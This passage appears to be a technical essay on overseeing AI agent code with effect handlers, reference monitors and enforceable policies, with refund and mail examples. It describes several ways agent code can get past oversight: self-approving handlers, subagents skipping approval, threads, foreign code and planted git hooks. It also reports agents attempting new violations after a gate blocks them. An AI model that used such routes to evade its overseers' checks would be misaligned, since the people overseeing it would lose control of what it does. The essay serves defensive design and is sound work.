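order_a    4000   paid           order_a    4000   paid
order_b   60000   denied
order_c    3500   denied
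```

The outer log contains only what reached the payment service. The two logs differ by $635, the amount that the handlers between them held back.

If a mock handled the payments, the inner log would contain three "paid" entries and the outer log would be empty. The outer log is therefore the right one for adding up money spent, while investigating the agent's behaviour requires the inner one. A mail log inside `mask_cards` stores the card numbers that the handler removes, so an overseer who doesn't want to keep them should log mail only outside it.

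### Agent code that approves its own refund

So far the overseer has written every handler. But agent code can install handlers too, and these are always nearer to its requests than the overseer's handlers are.

Suppose the overseer makes approval a separate operation, `ask_person`, and supplies a trusted function that uses it:

```
function careful_refund(order, cents)
    if cents > 10000 and ask_person(order, cents) != "yes"
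    then "denied"
    else refund(order, cents)
```

The model then writes this:

```
handler always_yes
    ask_person(order, cents; k) -> k("yes")
    return v -> v

with always_yes handle careful_refund(t.order_b, 60000)
```

The $600 goes out without the question reaching a person. Although the overseer wrote `careful_refund`, which handler applies depends on where the function runs. Leijen describes a Koka handler as binding an operation over the rest of the scope, and here that scope includes the call to `careful_refund`.

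The type check doesn't help either. Adding `always_yes` shrinks the call's effect row from `[ask_person, refund]` to `[refund]`, which is still a subset of what the overseer allows. The model may have written such a handler without hostile intent, as a mock to test its script, and then left it in.

`approve_refunds` avoids this problem because the approval happens inside its refund clause. Agent code can still wrap itself in its own `refund` handler. If that handler answers "paid" without forwarding the request, no money moves. If it forwards the request, even twice or with a changed amount, each forwarded request reaches `approve_refunds`. The refund clause runs outside `approve_refunds`, so its requests can reach only handlers further out, not the agent's handlers, which are all further in.

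The agent's handlers can therefore prevent or alter its requests and give its code false answers, but they can't answer on the overseer's behalf. The false answers may still do harm. If a script's own handler falsely returns "paid" for three refund requests, the script will mail the customer about $675 that never arrived. If that matters, the host can add the refund figures from the outer log to the mail.

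Sometimes approval has to be a separate operation, for example when a person approves a whole batch beforehand. `ask_person` can then return an approval value that only the overseer's code can create, much as ELBA hides the constructor of `Trusted Bib`, and `refund` can require that value as an argument. `always_yes` couldn't supply a valid approval unless it reused a value from an earlier one, so the refund handler should check that the value matches the order and the amount, and accept it only once.

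A bug report that Tan and colleagues cite describes a related failure in Goose, an open-source agent. The parent session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran such tools without asking the parent for approval. The requirement was part of the parent session's settings, so it didn't carry over to the sub-agent. A requirement in the handler for the tool's operation would also cover any sub-agent running inside that handler.

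### Capture by accident

A handler can also capture requests its author did not intend it to receive. *Abstraction-Safe Effect Handlers via Tunneling* (Zhang and Myers, 2019) shows this with two versions of a function that counts the elements of a tree that pass a test. The caller supplies the test as a function. One version, `fsize2`, visits the tree recursively and adds up the matches. The other, `fsize1`, uses an iterator that requests the `yield` operation for each match, and a handler inside `fsize1` adds one to the count each time.

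The two versions should be interchangeable, but they behave differently if the caller's test function also requests `yield`, to pass each element to a handler in the caller's own code. With `fsize2`, those requests reach the caller's handler. With `fsize1`, the counting handler is nearer and handles them instead. For a tree of five elements with two matches, `fsize1` returns 7 instead of 2, and the caller's handler receives nothing. Both versions pass the type checker and run without crashing.

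The same could happen to an overseer's log. Suppose a library saves money by handling `complete` itself and returning cached responses to repeated prompts. If agent code passes the library a function that also calls the model, those calls may also get cached responses, and a log further out will have no record of them.

### Masking, named handlers and tunnelling

Language designers have proposed several ways to control which handler receives a request. Most are meant to prevent accidents, so each is also worth checking against `always_yes`.

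Masking makes a request skip the innermost handler for its operation. In a Koka example from *First-Class Names for Effect Handlers* (Xie, Cong and colleagues, 2022), an outer handler answers `ask()` with 2 and an inner one answers it with 1, so `ask() + ask()` is 2. If the programmer masks the first `ask()`, the outer handler answers it and the sum is 3.

Xie and colleagues object that, to choose between handlers this way, a programmer must know exactly how many surround the code and in what order. That objection is decisive for agent code, because the model controls how many handlers it installs. If `careful_refund` masks one handler, the model can install `always_yes` twice, and the second copy still handles the request. If the model installs none, the mask skips the overseer's own handler.

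A named handler creates a name when the program installs it, and each request includes the name of the handler it is for. In Koka, the example becomes `h2.ask() + h1.ask()`, which is 3 regardless of what lies in between. The names are ordinary values, so a program can store them or pass them to functions. An example by Xie and colleagues opens two files, each with its own handler, and reads the first line of each. Without names, both reads would go to the inner handler and return the first line of the same file.

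A named request can go to the wrong place only if somebody supplies the wrong name. If `careful_refund` takes the approval handler's name as an argument, agent code can pass in the name of `always_yes`. The overseer should instead fill in the name beforehand and give the agent code the finished function:

```
with overseer <- approval_handler
    safe = (order, cents) -> careful_refund(overseer, order, cents)
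    agent(safe)
```

The agent code can call `safe`, but it can't change which handler receives the request inside it. *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects* (2025) compares such a name to a capability, a value that lets its holder use a particular resource.

A program can keep a handler's name after the handler has finished. Agent code could save `safe` from one ticket and call it during the next, when the original approval handler is gone. In Koka's simpler version of named handlers, that call raises an exception. In the other version, which Xie and colleagues call scoped effects, the compiler rejects the program. Each handler's type includes a variable that stands for its scope, and the wrapped code must type-check for every possible scope. The code therefore can't return anything whose type mentions its own scope, including a function that uses the handler's name. Haskell has long used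 the same technique to stop memory references from leaving the computation that created them.

Zhang and Myers's remedy, tunnelling, needs no names in the source code. A handler may handle only requests for operations listed in the types of the code around it, and all other requests pass through. The compiler does this by adding a hidden handler argument to every function whose type lists an operation. If the programmer hasn't specified a handler, the compiler chooses the nearest one in the program text rather than the nearest one at run time.

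In the tree example, the test function is written in the caller's code, so the compiler gives it the caller's handler. Its `yield` requests pass through `fsize1`, and the count is 2. Zhang and Myers prove that under this scheme a function can't intercept the operations of functions passed to it, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. They didn't explore how to implement tunnelling.

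Tunnelling doesn't stop `always_yes`. The type of `careful_refund` lists `ask_person`, the model calls `careful_refund` inside a handler for `ask_person`, and that handler is the nearest one in the text. The compiler would correctly treat the capture as intentional. As with named handlers, the overseer has to attach the approval handler to the function before passing it to the agent code.

Another approach is to hide the operation, because agent code can't contain a clause for an operation it can't name. *Abstracting Algebraic Effects* (Biernacki, Piróg and colleagues, 2019) develops a calculus and an experimental language for hiding operations, either by making them local to one part of a program or by having a module conceal their identity.

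OCaml offers something similar today. *Effect handlers for user-defined effects*, a textbook chapter on OCaml's handlers, declares an operation inside a local module so that every call gets a fresh one. An OCaml handler can match any operation without naming it, so agent code could still receive a hidden approval request and block it. But it couldn't answer "yes", because it has no value of the hidden operation's result type unless it forwards the request or uses OCaml's unsafe casts. If it blocked the request, the refund would fail, which is the safer outcome.

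Putting the decision in the refund handler is simpler than any of these and works in all four languages. Names or hidden operations are worth the added complexity when trusted functions have to run inside agent code and make their own requests.

### Tracking requests that a handler has answered

None of these remedies shows the overseer what happens between agent code and its own handlers, because even the innermost log records only requests that leave the agent code. The request summary in ETAS fills this gap by describing the possible sequences of requests, including those that a handler answers.

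Suppose a program has row ε and summary A. A handler covers the set of operations H, and its clauses have row ε_h and summary A_h. The typing rule for the handled program is then:

```
row        (ε \ H) ∪ ε_h
summary    pref(A ∥ A_h*)
```

The row loses the operations in H and gains the clauses' operations, as in Kammar and Pretnar's rule, while the summary loses nothing. The star means that the clauses can run any number of times, and the bars mean that their requests can fall anywhere among the program's own, with each side's requests staying in order. `pref` adds every shorter sequence that a run could stop at, since a clause may end the program early.

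Tan and colleagues use a function called `apply` as their main example. It requests approval for a patch (g) and, if the reply is yes, requests a write to the repository (w). Its row is {g, w}, and its summary allows g alone or g followed by w. The dry-run handler handles w with a clause that makes no requests. Under that handler, the row shrinks to {g}, but the summary still includes the sequence g, w. A rule about writes can therefore flag a write that never reached the disk.

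ETAS achieves this partly by allowing a handler clause to call its continuation at most once, and only as its last step. This excludes handlers such as `reverse`, from the OCaml chapter, which resumes the program before forwarding the request, so that "abc" comes out as "cba". Such a handler could make a write happen before its approval.

The restriction also excludes `approve_refunds`, because that handler stores its continuation in a table. In ETAS, approval is a separate operation that the host normally answers, and `always_yes` exploits this design.

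### Approval before a write

An ETAS programmer states the ordering rule as `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`. The compiler translates it into an expression for the permitted sequences:

```
1 ⊔ g ; (g ⊔ w)*
```

The 1 stands for no requests, ⊔ for "or", and the semicolon for "followed by". A run must either make no requests or start with an approval request. After that first request, approvals and writes may follow in any order. The rule permits no other operations unless the programmer adds them.

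From this expression the compiler builds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state at each request:

| Current state | After an approval request | After a write request |
|---|---|---|
| start | approved | rejected |
| approved | approved | approved |
| rejected | rejected | rejected |

The middle state is called "approved" for short, but a program reaches it by requesting approval, even if the request is denied. The automaton stays there after a write, so one request is enough for any number of writes. To require a separate request for each write, a programmer can attach the rule to a function that writes once, because the automaton starts afresh on each call. The caller's own automata keep running during the call, so a rule on a parent agent also covers the sub-agents it calls.

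Before the program runs, the compiler follows every sequence in the summary through the automaton and collects the states in which they end:

| Summary | Final states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| g, then perhaps w | approved | rule proved |
| w, then g | rejected | compile error |
| either g then w, or w then g | approved and rejected | program accepted with a run-time monitor |

In the last case, the automaton stays as a runtime monitor. If the program takes the bad branch, the monitor stops it at the write request, before any handler or the host receives it. Once the compiler has proved the rule, it may leave the monitor out.

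This check would catch a script that omits the approval request, but `always_yes` passes it. The agent code requests approval, its own handler replies yes, and the write follows, so the sequence is g, w and the rule holds. The sequence is the same if a person says no and the agent code writes anyway.

Tan and colleagues separate three checks. The ordering rule checks that the program requested approval, an `if` in the program checks the reply, and a host function called `grant` checks consent for the particular patch and path. When a model writes the program, it also writes the `if`, so the overseer has to rely on `grant`.

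The history of the run records handlers' answers separately from host actions, so `grant` can disregard an approval that came from `always_yes`. In the formal model, however, the history contains each request's arguments but not the reply, so the host needs its own record of what the person decided. An overseer who writes `grant` this way moves the decision to the point where the action happens, as `approve_refunds` does. The ordering rule is still useful because it rejects many faulty scripts before they start.

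### The theorems and tests behind ETAS

Tan and colleagues prove five theorems about a small core version of the language. Two establish ordinary type safety. A third shows that every request in a run falls within the program's summary, and that every action the host carries out falls within its row. A fourth shows that every run obeys its ordering rules, including any the compiler did not settle beforehand. The fifth concerns the permanent record of handled requests, and also shows that installing a handler never lets an action skip the host's checks. The guarantees about actions assume that every action on the world goes through the host (complete mediation).

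The theorems cover only the core language, so Tan and colleagues also tested the software. They used an independent Python model to compare the automata for 384 rules with a direct reading of each rule, on all 1,093 sequences of up to six approval, write or read requests. The two agreed in all 419,712 comparisons. This is good evidence that the translation from rules to automata is correct, at least for rules and sequences of this size.

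The compiler itself faced only six small programs. It accepted an approval followed by a write, with and without a dry-run handler around the write. The four it rejected had these faults:

| Fault | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| no approval request | write without a preceding approval |
| approval request after the write | write without a preceding approval |
| write inside a read-only function, answered by a local handler | operation not permitted by the rule |
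| unhandled write in a function with an empty row | operation outside the declared row |

The third case is the one an effect row alone would miss. The compiler also treats it differently from the theory. Because `pref` includes the empty sequence, the formal rule can't establish that the forbidden write happens, so it might accept the program and leave a run-time monitor to check for the write. The compiler determines that the write is certain and rejects the program immediately.

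The ten scripted Nomo scenarios covered only the agent's read controller, which decides whether to read a file or search the source. They used 1,417 of Nomo's 7,671 lines of code and included 12 model requests, five file reads and two searches.

None of these 19 requests was a write or an approval, so only the six small programs tested the compiler on the rule that approval must come before a write. Agent code didn't answer its own approval request in any of the six, and no attacker tried to influence the scripted replies. The results don't show how many model-written programs the compiler could accept or reject without a run-time monitor.

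Most of the remaining evaluation concerns speed, cost and accuracy. In the part most relevant to an overseer, two ETAS agents revised their own code five times, and each revision had to compile against fixed types and rules. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.9% on 256 financial questions and from 30% to 72% on 50 patent questions. The patent agent's code grew from 770 to 18,449 characters. Tan and colleagues don't report how many revisions the compiler rejected, or why.

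## Which policies a handler can enforce

Putting the approval inside the refund clause keeps agent code from answering its own request. But there are some rules no handler can enforce, even if every request reaches it and agent code can't interfere. Whether a handler can enforce a rule depends on when a violation becomes visible and on what information the handler has at that moment.

### Violations that show in a finite run

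Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done with different inputs. Write `good(s)` for the judgement that a run `s` is acceptable. Any policy the monitor can enforce must then meet three conditions:

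```
1   a program obeys the policy exactly when good(s) holds for each of its runs
2   if good(s) fails, it fails for every longer run that begins with s
3   if good(s) fails, it already fails after some finite number of steps
```

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property. A specific bad event violates it, and nothing that happens later can reverse the violation.

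A limit of $100 on a ticket's total refunds is a safety property, because once a run has paid $40 and $600, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A rule that a run must pay all the refunds on a ticket or none of them is not a safety property, because a run that has paid only the $40 breaks the rule but can still satisfy it by paying the other two refunds. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

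A handler can't enforce every safety property. For example, "no customer waits more than a day for an answer" is a safety property because a violation takes only a finite time, but a handler can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, since the customer would still be waiting.

Another of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The monitor has to remember only whether a read has happened. For confidential tickets, the handler is:

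```
handler no_mail_after_confidential
    state seen = false
    read_ticket(id; k) ->
        t = read_ticket(id)
        if is_confidential(t) then seen = true
        k(t)
    send_mail(customer, text; k) ->
        if seen
        then k("denied")
        else k(send_mail(customer, text))
    return v -> v
```

This also blocks a harmless reply to the customer who wrote the confidential ticket. Schneider points out that all monitors meant to prevent leaks have this flaw, because they enforce a stricter rule than intended.

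Like a refund count, `seen` has to outlast the script, because the model can copy the ticket's contents into a mail in the next script. `is_confidential` shouldn't rely on anything the customer wrote. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says that history-based rules can be more discriminating, but then depend on content that an attacker can write into the history.

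A policy can also permit an action because of earlier events. In an example from *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (Dam and Lundblad, 2018), a phone application may send a file over Bluetooth only if it is the file the user last approved. The monitor doesn't clear the approval after the application sends the file, so the application can send it again. A refund approval should work only once, as it does in `approve_refunds`.

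*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a guard can gain from tracking earlier actions. In its experiment, the model Qwen3-30B did a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task left 20 violations. A guard that added up the disclosures left none, and it blocked nothing in 120 control runs.

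*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to gates on agents' tool calls. A gate that must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the policy can enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations it has enough memory to recognise. Examples include per-recipient caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

Ray also asks whether an overseer can check a set of rules in advance, for instance to find out whether the rules can ever block anything. No general procedure can decide this if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A procedure does exist for a restricted language in which counters only go up. A handler clause can contain any code, so there is a good case for keeping policy clauses simple. *Tether* (2026) describes another check, in which an overseer states what a policy should guarantee,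 a language model drafts a proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof, which covers runs of any length. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments had 24 rules, enough to make mistakes likely.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

A handler can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, model a monitor as a machine that edits the stream of actions between a program and the world. Each of its powers corresponds to something a clause can do:

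| Power of the monitor | What the handler clause does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| accept an action | forwards the request and resumes with the answer | the $40 refund |
| stop the program | returns without calling `k` | "stopped: refund limit reached" |
| suppress an action | resumes without forwarding | "denied" for the $600 refund |
| insert an action | requests another operation | a log entry before each refund |

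An edit automaton has all four powers. Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by its soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) proves safety and transparency for a wrapper around effect handlers.

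Suppose a monitor must pass on each action of an obedient program before considering the next, and programs may attempt actions in any order. Then even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties, despite being able to suppress and insert actions. It can enforce more if it is allowed to hold back actions until the run so far is acceptable, then release them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, for runs that end, this enforces any policy for which a program can decide from each run alone whether that run is acceptable. In their example, a customer takes apples and pays for them, and the monitor releases the two actions only as a pair.

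A handler can do the same for "all the refunds or none", here with a limit of $500 on the total:

```
handler all_or_nothing
    state held = []
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        add refund(order, cents) to held
        k("paid")
    send_mail(customer, text; k) ->
        add send_mail(customer, text) to held
        k("sent")
    return v ->
        if total(held) <= 50000
        then carry_out(held); v
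        else "stopped: total too high"
```

The handler returns "paid" to the support program three times and "sent" once, without yet paying any refunds or sending any mail. The refunds total $675, so the return clause discards them and the mail when the program finishes. If the total had been small enough, it would have paid the refunds and then sent the mail.

A handler that holds back refunds must invent the result "paid" for the program to continue. If the payment service later declines one of the held refunds, the held mail is already wrong. The older edit-automaton model leaves out this problem because its programs never wait for results, so it can't represent even a program that reads a line and prints it. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) addresses this gap. Its monitors must return a result for each action before the program goes on, as a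 handler must if it resumes. They can also alter results, for example by removing hidden files from a directory listing. So a handler can safely hold back mail, because the result is nearly always "sent", but it can't hold back a ticket read without making up the ticket.

The order of monitors matters only because of these extra powers. Schneider shows that monitors that can only stop a program together enforce all their policies. In the previous section, swapping the limiter and the approval handler changed the payout from $40 to $75 because the program kept running after a refusal.

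### Sorting the overseer's rules

| Rule | What the handler needs | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 | the request | yes |
| At most $100 in refunds per ticket | earlier refunds | yes |
| No mail after reading a confidential ticket | earlier reads and a reliable flag | yes |
| No refund on an order already refunded by hand | the payment service's records | yes, apart from last-moment changes |
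| No mail containing another customer's data | labels on data | yes, but it also blocks some harmless mail |
| Every ticket eventually answered | the future | no, only a deadline |
| No customer deceived | the facts, and how the customer will understand the mail | no, only an estimate |

A handler can't enforce "every ticket is eventually answered" because, however long the customer has waited, a reply could still come later. The overseer can instead set a deadline and make the host responsible for meeting it. If the program ends without sending mail, a return clause can send a short notice that a colleague will reply. If the program hangs, no handler code runs, so the host needs a timer that sends the notice. This guarantees that the host sends the customer a message, but not that the message answers the question.

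A handler can't enforce "No customer deceived" either, but for a different reason. Sending a deceptive mail is a definite event, and `send_mail` passes the full text to the handler, but the text alone doesn't show whether it is true or how the customer will understand it. The overseer can enforce a narrower rule, such as that every amount in the mail must match the payment log. To check for other kinds of deception, a handler can have a language model judge the text.

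Ray tested 23 such judges on a simpler task, telling 97 ordinary instructions from 35 malicious ones, all taken from AgentDojo. Given one instruction of each kind, the judges ranked the malicious one as more suspicious between 66% and 86% of the time. Ray then set each judge's threshold so that it should miss at most 10% of malicious instructions. At that setting, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a 5% target, every judge had to block everything, mostly because 17 or 18 malicious examples are too few to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge. The judges also saw the instructions without context. A handler that relies on a judge will still make errors, and the overseer has to measure how often.

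### Where a value came from

A request contains values but not their history. Consider two ways to write the third refund:

```
refund(t.order_c, price(t.order_c))
refund(t.order_c, amount_named_in(t.text))
```

If the customer's message mentions $35, both lines reach the handler as `refund(order_c, 3500)`. In one case the amount comes from the shop's records, and in the other the customer chose it. The handler can't use the continuation to find out how the program computed the amount, because it can call the continuation but can't look inside it.

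The handler for `read_ticket` supplies the missing information by labelling each part of its answer with a source, such as "shop records" or "customer text". When the program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. The refund clause can then refuse any amount labelled "customer text". The code between the two requests has to preserve the labels. No handler can ensure this by itself, but ELBA does so with types.

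Model calls make labels coarse. Nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer, so the answer to `complete(prompt)` has to carry every label in the prompt. If the model reads two tickets and writes an email about one of them, the email carries the labels of both.

Labels on values also miss information that leaks through a choice:

```
a = read_ticket(881)
b = read_ticket(882)
if contains(a.text, "lawsuit")
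then send_mail(b.customer, "Please call us.")
else send_mail(b.customer, "Please write to us.")
```

Neither text contains anything from ticket 881, but the second customer's mail depends on what the first customer wrote. A stricter system can label everything that happens after the `if`. According to Pandey and colleagues, such a system rejects nearly every disclosure made after the program has read something private.

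### Rules that need two runs

Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free at the same times in two runs, but the assistant offers a 10 o'clock slot when the user has an ordinary meeting and an 11 o'clock slot when the meeting is a confidential job interview. Each offer is fine by itself, and only comparing the two runs reveals the leak. The rule is that two runs with the same task and the same permitted information must disclose the same things.

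A single run can't break this rule, because it always agrees with itself. A monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation of it. Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six agent guardrails, without running the code. The two best covered seven of eight kinds of violation, but none of the six covered this one.

Nine language models were also asked to judge the scheduling example. When shown one action at a time, eight never blocked it in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times. When shown both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials, and the other detected it in 17.

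A multi-shot handler could make this comparison by resuming the ticket read twice, once with the real ticket and once with the private detail replaced, faking all later actions, and comparing the resulting mails. Schneider's monitors cannot do this, but the method has weaknesses. A model may word two mails differently by chance, so the handler needs many runs and gets only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues at first mistook a difference in phrasing for a leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the slots offered were the same. The script itself may also depend on the private detail if the model read the ticket before writing the script.

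Prevention is usually easier. The `read_ticket` clause can remove the private detail before it resumes, so nothing in the script can depend on it. But then the agent can't use the detail for legitimate purposes either.

### Previewing the rest of the program

Schneider excluded monitors with information about a program's future. He noted that such information would make them more powerful and left open by how much. A multi-shot continuation gives a handler some of it, because the handler can run the rest of the program and look at the result:

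```
shallow handler preview
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        plan = with rehearse handle k(refund(order, cents))
        if ask_overseer(plan) == "approve"
        then k(refund(order, cents))
        else "stopped: plan refused"
    return v -> v
```

`rehearse` differs from `all_or_nothing` only in its return clause, which returns the held requests without carrying them out. `preview` is a shallow handler so that it intercepts only the first refund and neither run starts another preview.

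When the support program requests the $40 refund, the clause calls `k` inside `rehearse`. The program receives the reply "paid" for all three refunds and writes its mail. The overseer then sees the mail and a total of $675 before any money moves. If the overseer approves, the clause calls `k` again, and this time the requests go to the payment service.

This is the best use of continuations for an overseer. `approve_refunds` shows the $600 request only after the $40 refund has been paid, and it doesn't show the $35 refund or the mail. A cap on the total also acts too late to stop the $40 refund. `all_or_nothing` waits before paying anything, but it sends a mail that the program wrote from invented answers. `preview` discards that mail and lets the program write another from the real answers.

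`rehearse` doesn't cover `complete`, so the program pays for every model call twice, and the second mail may differ from the one the overseer approved. Recording and replaying the model's answers helps only as long as the prompts stay the same. If the payment service declines the $600 refund, the prompt for the summary changes, and the customer gets a mail that nobody has approved.

In-place changes to data in memory can also cause trouble, because calling `k` a second time doesn't undo those made by the first run. If the script adds each refund to a list, the rehearsal may leave three entries in it, and the final mail then reports $1,350.

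The most serious weakness is that a preview, like any mock run, assumes particular answers. If the overseer approves everything in the plan except the $600 refund, the program may then do something that wasn't in the plan. Ray proves that data from uninterrupted runs can't determine what an agent will do after a gate blocks an action. Two agents can behave identically until the block, after which one stops and the other attempts a new violation. He also ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. For one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 5 only when it was on. For a weaker gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are a good reason not to assume that blocking an action leaves the rest of the run unchanged.

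The handler can also rehearse refusals, but the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does in mock runs. It takes less work to preview again before each refund, using the real answers so far. For ten refunds, that means rehearsing 55 refund requests.

Alternatively, the overseer can limit the live run to the refunds in the approved plan, as it can after a mock run. The live run may still pay less than planned, but it can't pay more or pay anyone else. This limit is an ordinary safety property, and a one-shot handler can enforce it.

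The preview doesn't strictly need a multi-shot continuation either. The support program does nothing irreversible before its first refund, so the overseer can run the whole script under `rehearse` and then run it again live with the same recorded ticket. This also works in OCaml. A multi-shot continuation mainly avoids repeating the part before the refund, which helps if that part is long.

The continuation also ends where the script ends, so the preview leaves out any script the model writes next. A preview is most useful when one script takes several costly actions with predictable results, such as refunding a batch of orders. If the agent writes a new script for each refund, the preview shows little more than the refund request.

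## Making sure every action reaches a handler

All the handlers so far, including `small_refunds` and `preview`, depend on agent code affecting the outside world only by making requests. A script that can connect directly to the payment service can pay the $600 without running any handler clause.

### Three conditions on a reference monitor

In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access a program makes to files, networks and other resources. James Anderson set out three conditions for one in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Every access must go through the monitor, a condition engineers now call complete mediation. The program must be unable to tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

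A handler provides complete mediation only for requests. A refund request from inside `small_refunds` must pass through the handler's clause to reach the host, but an action that isn't a request never reaches that clause.

How well a handler resists tampering depends on where it keeps its data. `limit_refunds` stores its count in a variable that is out of scope for agent code, so agent code written in a type-safe language can't change it. But the handler and the agent code share one process, so a C library or an unsafe cast could overwrite the count in memory. If the overseer moves the count to a file so that it outlasts the script, any script that can write to that file can reset its own limit. The log and the rules are vulnerable in the same ways.

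`small_refunds` is six lines long, so a programmer can check it in a minute. That is an advantage over a filter that has to recognise refunds in shell commands. However, the overseer also relies on the compiler, the runtime, the host and the operating system, which together are far too large for one person to read.

### Ways around a handler

In Koka, Unison and OCaml, a direct call to the built-in file or network functions bypasses every handler, although in Koka and Unison such a call is visible in the types. The other ways to bypass handlers are harder to find in the source code.

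Foreign code is one of them. When a program calls a function written in C, the compiler generally relies on the type a programmer declared for it. A function declared as pure can still open a network connection, and its effect row will be empty.

A handler also doesn't intercept what programs do when a script starts them. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues give the example of the JavaScript package `eslint-scope`. Installing version 3.7.2 ran a script that read the user's authentication tokens and sent them over the network. If agent code had installed the package through `run_shell`, a handler would have received one request for the installation but none for reading or sending the tokens.

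Agent code can also leave behind code for another program to run later. Git, for instance, runs a program called a hook before each commit. In tests by Lamprou and colleagues, a malicious hook tried to copy the computer's list of user accounts into a project's README file. A script that is allowed to write to the project's directory could install such a hook, and the developer's own Git would run it hours after the script's handlers had finished.

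Threads are a problem because the runtime looks for handlers on the stack of the code that makes the request, and a new thread usually starts with its own stack. A refund request from that thread may therefore have no handler. In OCaml it then raises an exception, which is safe, but if the host carries out every unhandled request, it pays the $600. To prevent this, the overseer can put the only call to the payment service inside the outermost handler, as `pay_refunds` did in Koka, and have the host refuse everything else.

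Subagents can escape in the same way. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report in which a Goose subagent skipped its parent's approval step. Handlers would not have prevented this if the subagent had started as a separate process, because a new process doesn't inherit its parent's handlers. The code that starts subagents has to install the full set of handlers each time.

Finally, an agent's program may generate and run new code. *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out that if the new code runs without the same restrictions, a system may check everything the original program does and still leave a gap. It proposes treating the evaluation of generated code as a governed effect. The support program would then declare an operation such as `run_script(code)`, whose handler type-checks the new script and runs it inside the same handlers as the original program.

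### When an action does more than its request

Even a request that reaches the right handler may have effects that aren't apparent from its name and arguments. For example, if the payment service starts mailing customers a receipt with each refund, `refund(order_a, 4000)` will send mail without running the clause for `send_mail`.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the condition that rules this out. Write `Req(a)` for the effects that an action `a` requests, and `Eff(S, a)` for the effects it really has when the system is in state `S`. Let `P` be the effects the agent may currently have and `B` the upper limit that the user set at the start. Then the monitor needs the whole chain to hold:

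```
Eff(S, a)  ⊆  Req(a)  ⊆  P  ⊆  B
```

A monitor can check the second and third steps by comparing sets. The step from `Eff` to `Req` is a claim about how the tools behave, and it can stop being true when somebody updates a tool, even if the agent code and handlers stay the same.

Zhang and Zhang prove that if the chain holds for every action, no effect exceeds the limits the user set. The proof also assumes complete mediation, a monitor that the agent can't control, and subagents whose permissions stay within the same limits. It doesn't show that an action is what the user wanted, and it doesn't rule out information leaking through a combination of permitted actions, such as reading a ticket and then sending mail.

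Checking the first step means looking at the code of the tools. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built a prototype that does this for tools written in Rust. One of their test tools writes text to a file, as its description says, but also reports the size of the text to a statistics server. (The researchers added the reporting themselves, after a similar leak in a real agent.)

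The prototype analyses the tool's code and lists the kinds of effect it can have, here writing files and using the network. The list doesn't include which files the tool will write to, because the path is known only at run time. So the tool's developer replaces each direct call with a wrapper that checks the path against rules sent with the request. Before the tool runs, a second analysis confirms that no unwrapped call remains and that the tool doesn't alter the rules before they reach the wrapper, which amounts to checking complete mediation.

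Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on three coding scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In the harmful versions, the agent wrote a configuration file to the wrong place, a tool reported on proprietary code, and a `git push` published a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 | 1 |
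| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and wrappers | 3 | 3 |

Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often the prototype would fail, and the researchers supplied the correct rules for each. The analysis also doesn't cover what happens inside shell commands, databases and web services, so it has to assume the worst about them. For a remote tool, the overseer needs proof that the server is running the version somebody analysed. The payment service in the support program is one such tool, and the overseer has to rely on its documentation and on comparing its records with the log.

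### A proof for verified programs linked with unverified code

Some researchers have proved that certain systems leave no way around the monitor. F* is a programming language whose compiler checks a programmer's proofs about a program. These proofs usually assume that any library the program uses behaves as promised. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă et al., 2023) presents SCIO*, which replaces those assumptions with checks at run time. An overseer could use SCIO* with a verified host as the program and agent code as the library.

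The main example for SCIO* is a web server with a proof that it answers every visitor. An untrusted plug-in writes the answers, and it could break the guarantee by reporting success without sending anything. When the plug-in returns, SCIO* checks whether an answer was sent, and if not, the server sends an error message.

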